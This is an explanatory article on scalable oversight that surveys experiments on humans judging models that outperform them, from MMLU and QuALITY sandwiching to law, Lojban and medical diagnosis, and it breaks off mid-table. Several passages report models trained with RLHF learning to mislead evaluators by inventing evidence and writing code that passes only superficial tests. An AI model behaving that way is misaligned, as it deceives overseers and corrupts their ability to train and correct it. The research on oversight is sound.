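# Tasks on Which Language Models Already Outperform Their Human Overseers, and Their Use for Testing Oversight

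## What it means for a model to outperform its overseer

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems, mostly language models, that do a task better than their supervisors could. An overseer is the person or weaker model that decides whether a model's output counts as good. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, and noted that no system yet exceeded human abilities so broadly. Since then, models have overtaken most of their likely overseers at tasks including finding software bugs, writing olympiad proofs and answering specialist legal questions. Scalable oversight methods are still used mostly in research. As of October, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production,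 according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

### Why someone has to judge

For some tasks, developers can train a model without relying on anyone's opinion of its answers, for example by checking whether a program it writes passes its tests. Most work has no such check, so developers use ratings instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of the model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers still rely heavily on ratings from human experts or other language models in areas such as creative writing and the design of experiments.

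The answers that are correct, the answers a rater approves and the answers that training rewards can differ. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading comprehension and programming, and paid people to judge the answers before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. The models were small, at about seven billion parameters, and the programming reward was a deliberately crude imitation of a hurried human check, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. But if raters cannot tell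 good answers from persuasive ones, training on their ratings still favours persuasive answers.

An overseer does more damage by approving a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues point out that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

In a November 2026 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared the situation to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Unlike the child, who is worse than the adult at everything, today's overseers are worse than models at some tasks and better at others, which is why researchers can study the problem.

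### Performance gaps and evaluation gaps

A model can outperform its overseer at doing a task (a performance gap) or at judging finished work on that task (an evaluation gap).

A newspaper editor might have a sudoku and an opinion essay to prepare. A model solves the sudoku in seconds, while the editor needs twenty minutes but can still check the finished grid, so there is a performance gap but no evaluation gap. The editor writes a better essay than the model, but the model catches more of the factual errors in it, which makes this an evaluation gap without a performance gap. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the same two kinds of work to show that checking can take far less effort than doing, or far more.

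This distinction mattered in experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who tested five pairs of models in which the weaker model acted as judge. The stronger model solved more problems in every pair. For instance, the open model gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% of a set of competitive programming problems, while the smaller gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0%. But in this pair and one other, the two models were about equally good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and giving the smaller model a critique from the larger one brought no measurable benefit. In the other three pairs, the larger model was clearly the better judge, and its critiques helped. Five pairs are too few to settle the matter, and in the two pairs where critiques didn't help, the judges also did much less checking of their own once they had a critique. Still, the results suggest that a helper must not only be better at solving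 problems but also see something about the finished answer that the overseer would miss.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people think checking is normally the easy part because they judge from problems they chose for having answers that are easy to check. Checking becomes hard when something is searching for cases that will fool the checker, because the check then has to hold for every possible input. Training against an overseer's ratings can amount to such a search, even if nobody intends it.

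### Better than whom

The people who rate answers or approve a model's work are usually laypeople, paid contractors or working professionals, and rarely the best in their field. A model can outperform a typical overseer years before it matches the best expert. *Superhuman isn't well specified* objects to words such as "superhuman" and "human-level" because they reduce many separate comparisons like these to a yes or no.

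An overseer's time and tools matter as much as who the overseer is. The readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Other readers had supplied the answer key with no time limit, so people of ordinary ability could answer the questions given enough time, and the result applies to people in a hurry. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code and write their own tests. They would presumably have done worse without those tools.

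A claim that a model outperforms humans means little unless it specifies which humans, how much time they had and what tools they used. Some research gives these details. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR timed more than 800 attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and disclosed that the human times for 21 of its 169 tasks were researchers' estimates. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for testers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the exact field of anyone described as an expert.

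### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that researchers should start practising on existing gaps between models and their overseers. Her example was GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It had learned from a great deal of medical text and could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. The challenge was for people who knew less than the model to get its best advice and to know when they had it. Cotra saw this as a small version of the long-run problem of supervising systems more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything.

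To be "narrowly superhuman" in Ajeya Cotra's sense, a model only has to beat some sizeable group of people, such as online crowdworkers, at one task. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman in a much stronger sense and probably made moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Cotra set it aside because its training did not depend on human judgement. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a computer can generate the training signal, and enough training on wins and losses will bring out the program's full ability. Training a Go program therefore gives researchers no practice in coping with overseers whose judgement is weak.

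She preferred what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, summarising and writing stories, for which no simple automatic score is adequate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is also a fuzzy task, because nobody can safely test an advanced system by deploying it where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to run substitute tests and then judge how much those tests reveal.

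Fuzzy tasks create a difficulty for the experimenter too. Without an automatic score, how does anyone find out whether the oversight worked? Cotra's answer was sandwiching: choose a model that is better than its overseers but worse than a group of experts, and let the experts score the result. With details that Bowman and colleagues later added, a full experiment runs like this:

1. Researchers pick a task and a model that sits between the two groups. Cotra suggested code overseen by people who cannot program, physics or economics answers overseen by people who know little of the subject, and translation between English and French overseen by people fluent in only one of them.
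2. Experts train a version of the model with their own careful feedback. Its performance sets the standard.
3. Non-experts try to get the same performance from the model. They may use any technique they like, but no help from the experts, and that rules out anything the experts have already written.
4. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model does the task reliably.
5. The experts examine the result and compare it with the version they trained.
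6. The researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the exercise.

The difference between the two versions measures how well the technique works. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses this measure in an experiment where non-experts guide a model in writing software requirements, which are much easier to assess than the finished program. Step 4 is the most important to watch because, with a model that surpasses every expert, there would be no step 5, and the non-experts' confidence would have to be right the first time.

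Cotra expected the non-experts to need some mix of aids. Models might define technical terms, summarise relevant papers, or explain their own answers in simpler language. Researchers might also split a problem among many people, and get better at training them and at telling their good judgements from their mistakes.

Her proposal contained an easier test and a stricter one. The easier test is whether people can train a model to do a task better than they could do it themselves. The stricter test is whether they can train it to do the task "better than they could even recognize or verify unaided". By her account, the best project of the time had met only the easier test. In that project, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model in 2020 to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries beat those the posters had written, but did not really go beyond what the paid raters could assess. When trainers cannot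 judge the work on their own, a model can help them only if it judges better than they do.

Sandwiching stops being possible once no expert outperforms the model. Cotra thought that techniques that had worked for overseers at several levels of ability had a good chance of working on models somewhat more capable than the best experts, and that most of the research could be done before models surpassed those experts. She presented this as a starting assumption.

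### Natural and induced gaps

When a person who cannot program oversees a model that writes code, the gap between them is natural, meaning that it comes from what each of them can do. Experimenters often find it easier to create a gap by handicapping the overseer, as with the three-minute limit on the readers. Others withhold the text that a question is about from the overseer, or use a weak model as the judge.

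Induced gaps are convenient because the experimenter can lift the handicap, give similar readers as much time as they want, and use their answers as ground truth for scoring everyone else. The drawback is that a technique may succeed only by undoing the handicap. Elasky and colleagues describe this pattern in earlier work on debate, where two models argue in front of a judge. Debate beat one-sided advice when the judge could not see the passage under discussion, but the advantage weakened when the judge could. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the missing text, which would not help an overseer who has all the evidence but cannot follow it.

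### Three numbers and the deference baseline

Any test of oversight needs to measure how well the overseer does alone, how well the model does alone, and how well the overseer does with the model's help. Researchers often report only the first and the last. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. To tell whether the students were overseeing the model, we also need its score without them. A score of 70% would mean they corrected some of its mistakes, while 90% would mean they rejected some of its correct answers.

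Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured all three for health advice, Cotra's example. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the scenarios directly. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, who could use a search engine or anything else they would use at home, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models.

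In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers examined closely, the person's opening message left out needed information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often failed to include it in their final answer.

The deference baseline is the accuracy an overseer would get by always accepting the model's answer, which is the model's own score. (In the health study, this is the model's score when it has the whole scenario.) If an overseer who receives help still scores below this baseline, their judgement is making the results less accurate than deference would. The baseline quickly becomes harder to beat as models improve. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model is right 90% of the time. An overseer who wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers loses 4.5 points of accuracy, and must catch 45%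 of its errors to match the baseline. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same overseer loses almost five points and can recover at most one, so they score below the baseline even if they catch every error.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) argues that researchers should test every oversight method against simply deferring to the model, and earlier evidence suggests that many methods would fail this test. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person typically lowered its score.

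Deferring to the model is not oversight. An overseer who accepts every answer may judge 90% of them correctly, if the model is right that often, and still be useless for training, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward. They would also approve whatever the model did if it began to mislead on purpose.

Debate and open consultancy are two common ways of helping an overseer. In debate, two instances of a model argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In open consultancy, a single model argues for the answer it prefers, and the overseer decides whether to accept it. When *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested open consultancy, the consultant picked the correct answer on 88%, 84% and 71% of questions in three families of task, so a judge who always agreed would have scored the same. An older version of consultancy assigns the model the wrong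 answer half the time. Always agreeing then scores 50%, which is a much easier baseline to beat, but this version poorly represents a model that is usually right.

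## General knowledge and timed reading: the first experiment

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried a simplified version of Cotra's still untested sandwiching proposal. Their participants could chat with a model but not train it, and the researchers used the answer keys of two existing tests in place of experts. They wanted to find out whether people who did worse than a model at a task could use the model to reach better answers than either did alone.

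### The set-up

The first experiment used two tests made up of four-option questions, MMLU and QuALITY. The MMLU questions come largely from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. A typical one describes a deed that restricts how buyers may divide up farmland and asks for the legal name of the restriction. The QuALITY questions are about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly short stories. Participants had five minutes with a text that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

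The gap on MMLU was mostly natural, because participants lacked the specialist knowledge, although web search, which they did not have, would have narrowed it. The gap on QuALITY was induced by a time limit that prevented participants from reading the text. Any fluent, college-educated adult should be able to answer the questions after reading it.

The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have favoured the unaided scores. The model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic had trained it with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. On MMLU it received only what the participant typed, while on QuALITY the software gave it the whole text. Participants could clear the conversation history at any point, which helped because the model tended to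 stick to its earlier mistakes.

Participants saw the correct answer after each question. Real overseers get no such feedback, but the participants seem to have learned little from it, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each test's results. Working alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both well above the model, so neither fit a study of people whom the model outperforms. The exclusions were reasonable, but they left only four people per test and removed those the model was least likely to help.

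### The results

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts (MMLU) or untimed readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

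The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, rated highest. On MMLU, its prompt also included five sample questions with answers.

On both tests, people using the model beat its best score by about ten points. They therefore beat the deference baseline.

The performance gap on MMLU was small, however. When asked directly, the model did exactly as well as the average participant. With its best method it scored eight points higher, but four people's combined votes matched that score. On QuALITY, the model led the average participant by 18 points, and combining people's votes barely helped.

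Participants said that on MMLU they came to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some said they asked for definitions before showing it the full question, or asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, wiping the model's memory in between. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the text to check that they were real.

Cross-examination could still fail. One participant needed to know which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. In three fresh conversations, the model favoured the democratic style every time, although it named laissez-faire as the style that had produced the least work in one conversation and authoritarian in another. It also denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most. The participant chose "democratic", but the answer key gave "authoritarian". Because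 the model had favoured the same wrong answer each time, comparing its responses gave the participant little reason to doubt it.

Help from the model also raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, which was higher than their accuracy. Even when the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### What the transcripts suggest

Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts to find the source of the improvement. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest when participants had not consulted the model. Recchia and colleagues found a larger difference in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, where participants averaged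 3.61 messages for correct answers and 5.80 for incorrect ones.

If participants had succeeded by cross-examining the model, we might have expected longer conversations to go with better answers. The researchers suggest that some of the gain came from a simpler strategy, in which participants relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't.

The evidence for this is indirect. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. Someone who defers to the model needs only one message, so the long conversations that ended in wrong answers look more like failed attempts at checking than like deference. The high accuracy of people who never consulted the model is good evidence for the first half of the strategy, answering what you know. Message counts are much weaker evidence of how people handled the other questions.

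There was no such pattern on QuALITY. Participants sent an average of 4.53 messages before right answers and 4.54 before wrong ones, and the replication found no significant difference either. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the strategy was of little use there because participants didn't know the stories beforehand and couldn't read them in five minutes, so they could answer few questions at once without the model. People working alone did score well above the 25% expected from guessing, but they had the full five minutes to look for clues.

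This makes the QuALITY result better evidence of checking than the MMLU result, even though the QuALITY gap was artificial. A participant who searched the story for a quotation and failed to find it had caught an error by the model. But this kind of checking requires a text that the overseer can understand.

Some of the gain on both tests may also have come from participants asking the model better questions. Bowman and colleagues noted that participants' prompts seemed to lead the model to argue for the correct answer more often than it chose that answer when tested alone. If so, the model-alone scores understate how well participants could have scored by deferring to it.

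### How a team can win without checking anything

Simple arithmetic shows how far the strategy of answering what you know and deferring otherwise can go. Suppose people know the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guess the rest. They get a quarter of the remaining 60% right by luck, for a total of 55%. Suppose also that the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not people know the answer. People who answer what they know and copy the model on everything else will score

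40% + (0.70 × 60%) = 82%.

They beat their own score by 27 points and the model's by 12, although nobody has examined any of the model's answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 40% + (0.95 × 60%) = 97%, and the gain over the model falls from 12 points to 2.

The gain over the model equals the share of questions that people know times the model's error rate on those questions, which is 40% × 30% in the first case and 40% × 5% in the second.

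These figures assume independence, meaning that the model is no more likely to be right on questions people know than on questions they don't. If the 70% model instead knows everything the people know, it gets all of the 40% of questions they know right, and half of the other 60%. The strategy then also scores 70%, so the gain disappears. A model can therefore make an overseer's knowledge redundant while still getting 30% of questions wrong.

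The calculation also assumes that people are never mistaken about what they know. If they sometimes are, keeping their own answers helps only when they are right more often than the model on the questions they think they know.

The MMLU scores fit this account. A person who scores 57.2% partly by guessing knows about 43% of the answers. If that person deferred on the rest to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, and participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model's accuracy is unlikely to be exactly independent of what people know, and people's knowledge doesn't divide neatly into knowing and guessing. The gain over the model's best score was 9.8 points. For deferring in this way to produce all of that gain, the model would have had to be wrong on 23% of the questions people knew, which is plausible for a 2022 model that was bad at arithmetic.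 Participants may well have caught some errors too, but the scores can be explained without assuming they did.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

How much a team can gain therefore depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap. Researchers made this point before anyone applied it to scalable oversight. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020) found smaller gains from AI assistance on a task where the AI's errors correlated more strongly with people's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) derives that a team that chooses between its two members' answers by how confident each member is can outperform both only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.8.

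*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap in errors between a more recent model, GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered specialist knowledge, long texts, fact-checking and spotting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority vote 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 15%. Some of the overlap probably comes from pooling easy and hard tests, but it suggests that assuming independence overestimates how well people and the model would do as a team.

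A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have gained all 8.9 points. The best rule based on confidence gained 0.4 points, far too small a gain for the experiment to detect reliably. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to listen to a person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in forecasting, where prompts designed to make a model's errors differ from people's had limited success.

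In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI verdicts in a fact-checking task by choosing between them based on confidence, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. They also found that people relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence the AI had found. The QuALITY participants who asked for quotations had discovered much the same technique.

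### Testing for error detection

If a team outperforms both its members, that doesn't prove it can detect the model's errors. To test this, researchers need to separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong, and see whether the model's help improves people's answers to the ones it got wrong.

Xu and colleagues made this comparison on a set of questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But they improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The improvement came mostly from people adopting the model's correct suggestions.

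Overseers matter most on questions where they don't know the answer and the model is wrong. An overseer who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest gets all of these wrong.

### The same tests with current models

MMLU no longer works as a sandwiching task, because models have caught up with the expert estimate of 90%. The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists a top score of 92.7%, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on a version translated into 14 languages. Developers now more often report MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question, where scores are typically 16% to 33% lower. By early 2026 the leading 15 models all scored above 87% on it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In June the testing company Vals AI measured 91.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

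If Bowman's participants used a model that scored 92.7% on MMLU, answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest would put them about three points above the model, even if their errors and the model's were independent. With 100 questions, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Stanford HAI also reports invalid questions in several parts of MMLU, so when a model gets so few wrong, some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

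QuALITY remains more useful for testing oversight, at least with smaller models. On a set of its harder questions, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini scored 80.6%, against 51.5% for the average person and 61.1% for a majority vote. That gap is wider than in 2022, and the model still made enough mistakes for an overseer to catch. However, the questions have been public for years, so GPT-5-mini may have seen some in training, and more capable models would presumably make fewer errors.

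Repeating the experiment today would require questions that most participants cannot answer and that the model still often gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues based their own experiments on law, surgery and an invented language.

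## Legal and surgical questions judged by non-experts

People who already know some of the answers can outscore a model without finding any of its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects their participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. Every question had two possible answers. Experts wrote the Lojban questions, adapted the others from specialist materials so that nobody could find them word for word online, and checked the answers. The gap between the participants and the model was natural, because participants had the same information as the model and lacked only the training.

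### Questioning a model in conversation

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people hired through the research platform Prolific each answered four questions, one per subject, first on their own and then after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. They also gave people the tactics that Bowman's participants had described. People had no web access and spent about seven minutes on each question.

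Alone, participants got 55% right, little better than guessing. With the chat they reached 69%, significantly below the deference baseline of 75%.

Half the participants had first read a one-turn debate, in which the model argued briefly for each of the two answers. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The planned analysis did not find that the debates improved accuracy overall, but an unplanned comparison found that people who had read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* had reported a similar advantage with models as judges, but in that study debate also lowered accuracy when the consultant was right. Recchia's participants showed no such drop, so the finding is worth testing in a larger study.

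In 72 of 192 cases, people ended up with the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong. The researchers read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model had argued for the correct answer, so the participant only had to agree. In another 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. So some laypeople can catch errors by asking questions. The researchers point out that this would not work on a model whose mistaken beliefs were consistent with one another, or on one that was good at deceiving.

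### Adding twenty minutes of research

For the main experiment, the researchers hired 106 British freelancers, gave them 48 questions over several weeks and let them use the web. For each question, participants

1. estimated how likely each answer was to be right
2. read an answer, with reasoning, from the June 2023 version of GPT-4
3. revised their estimate
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and using no generative AI
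5. gave a final estimate.

This is a form of open consultancy. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They earned $17.50 per question, and 39 of them, in a second wave, could earn another $15 for each correct answer.

Half the participants also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One test item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed by one word, which GPT-4 took to mean crying in one and screaming in the other, and it chose the one with crying. Its guidance was to look up both words first.

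Participants with guidance scored 73% and those without scored 74%, so neither of Recchia's groups did better than it would have by always deferring. Always deferring would have got 36 questions right, about half a question more than a score of 74%. On average, then, participants rejected at least one correct answer for every error they corrected. The guidance seems to have done harm in the first wave (72% against 74%), but there was no significant difference in the second.

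Ten more people did the research without seeing any answers from GPT-4. With a web browser and 20 minutes, they averaged 73%, which almost closed the performance gap. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, against 4 among the people who saw GPT-4's answers without guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. We'd expect this difference in spread if seeing the answers pulled everyone towards the model's own score, helping the weakest participants and holding back the best. But we can't be sure, because the group had only ten people and they weren't randomly assigned.

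The guidance was part of the problem. Experts judged that, on average, only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong would help a non-expert find the right answer. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Every list contained at least one useful suggestion, but participants had to work out which suggestions were useful. The suggestions also came from the same model that had made the mistakes, so they were unlikely to cover what participants had missed.

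### Why research made people more confident

On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong, and even in the wave with bonuses for accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A related tendency, automation bias, leads people to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to give too little attention to evidence against it. According to participants' notes, one decided that hearsay was admissible because it seemed to fit several exceptions, and saw no reason to choose the other option. Another accepted a wrong medical answer after finding nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

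Participants became more confident in the model's wrong answers after researching them. It can be reasonable to trust an answer more after finding nothing against it, but if people weigh evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average as they learn more, even if some searches mislead them. Either participants gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the model, or the web was misleading on these questions. The second explanation is hard to rule out because there were only 12 wrong answers, and GPT-4 may have learned some of its mistakes from the same web pages. The research was still somewhat informative, since participants gained less confidence when the model was wrong than when it was right.

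The two biases call for different remedies. If people trust the answer because it came from a machine, hiding its source might help. If they trust it because they saw it before looking for evidence, hiding the answer until they finish their research would be better. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone in the two main groups saw the answer first and knew where it came from.

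A common precaution is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the measures that have reduced over-reliance. Recchia's participants did this on every question, but many presumably had no real opinion to commit to.

Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and overruling a legal argument takes far more work than changing a label.

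Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two simple aids on two-choice questions, that they did not try debates with several rounds, and that expert judges might be less prone to the bias. Their results are weak evidence about whether better methods of scalable oversight could work. GPT-4 is also long out of date. A current model would make fewer mistakes on questions like these and would probably argue for its mistakes more skilfully.

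### Current models and physicians

The freelancers could almost close the gap with GPT-4 by searching the web, but physicians have not been able to do the same with newer models. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional is a test covering consultations, clinical writing and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on it when running in OpenAI's product for clinicians. Answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built both the model and the test, although about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose models' weaknesses.

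*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports another comparison, in which a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above answers that other physicians had written with the same unlimited time and web access.

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), independent researchers Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the records of 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department to OpenAI's o1 model and to two attending physicians, who are fully qualified specialists. At triage, when least is known about the patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. By the time of admission to hospital, its lead over the better physician had narrowed to 79.7% against 75.9%. Two other physicians scored the answers and could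 almost never tell which came from a model. The comparison involves only two physicians, but o1 is now two years old and newer models may do better.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 150 simulated primary-care consultations in Polish. Each doctor or model had to question the patient before giving a diagnosis and a plan. Eight physicians, three of them still in training, put the correct diagnosis first in 57.0% of cases. Four general-purpose models scored between 66.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 78.7% (Kimi K3), with Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%. On a 100-point scale for initial treatment, Opus 5 scored 86.6 and the physicians 61.2.

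Several of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, a medical AI product that scored highest for diagnosis, at 82.0%. They have less of a stake in the general-purpose models' lead over physicians, but physician reviewers scored those models in a separate round from the human doctors, so small differences between the two groups mean little. In eight cases all five AI systems ranked a wrong diagnosis first, and in seven of them every physician who saw the case did too.

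*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that such studies handicap physicians by reducing patients to text. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, and some of the information in a written case comes from another doctor's judgement. This is a strong objection to the claim that models are better doctors, but it matters less for oversight experiments, which can use written cases.

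*KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinical tasks, and Claude Opus 5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of them. It met the full standard in only 29.4%, since that also required asking every essential question and completing the right clinical actions. An overseer who checked only the diagnosis would therefore approve much incomplete work.

The physician's seniority also matters. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, an attending physician scored 80%, below all three models tested. A chief physician did better than the models, most clearly on questions that required reasoning. With one doctor at each level, this is only an illustration, but the models scored between the two doctors, as sandwiching requires.

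All of these studies concern diagnosis, treatment plans or medical advice. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their cases don't represent surgical decisions, so the evidence on surgery still comes mostly from exam-style questions like Recchia's.

### Whether physicians catch the errors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians can notice the mistakes of a model that diagnoses more accurately than they do. The 46 participants were physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. They answered a question, then read the answer and cited sources of an AI assistant running on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model. They judged whether the sources supported the assistant's answer, and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

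That is a large improvement, but the published counts imply that the assistant was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better still by always accepting its answer. An overseer is needed when the assistant is wrong, and in those cases seeing its answer made the physicians less accurate. The assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before seeing its answer and in only 31 afterwards, and they corrected none of the 44 they had initially got wrong.

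Citations had a large effect. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the assistant's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support in the sources. Still, the pattern is much like the one among the freelancers, who also grew more confident when they found something that agreed with the model.

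*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which researchers planted errors in some of GPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult the recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of the six cases.

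These averages include the three cases without errors. If the whole loss came from the three with errors, physicians scored over 20 points lower on those three. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given bad advice did worse than they would have alone.

Two earlier trials of GPT-4 do allow that comparison, and Brodeur and colleagues used the results as a reference for o1. In one, 50 generalist physicians diagnosed six difficult cases. In the other, physicians decided how to manage patients' care in five cases. The table shows the median scores from these trials beside the average accuracy in the experiments by Recchia's and Chanda's teams.

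| Task | People without the model | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, surgery and Lojban, chat only (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 69% |
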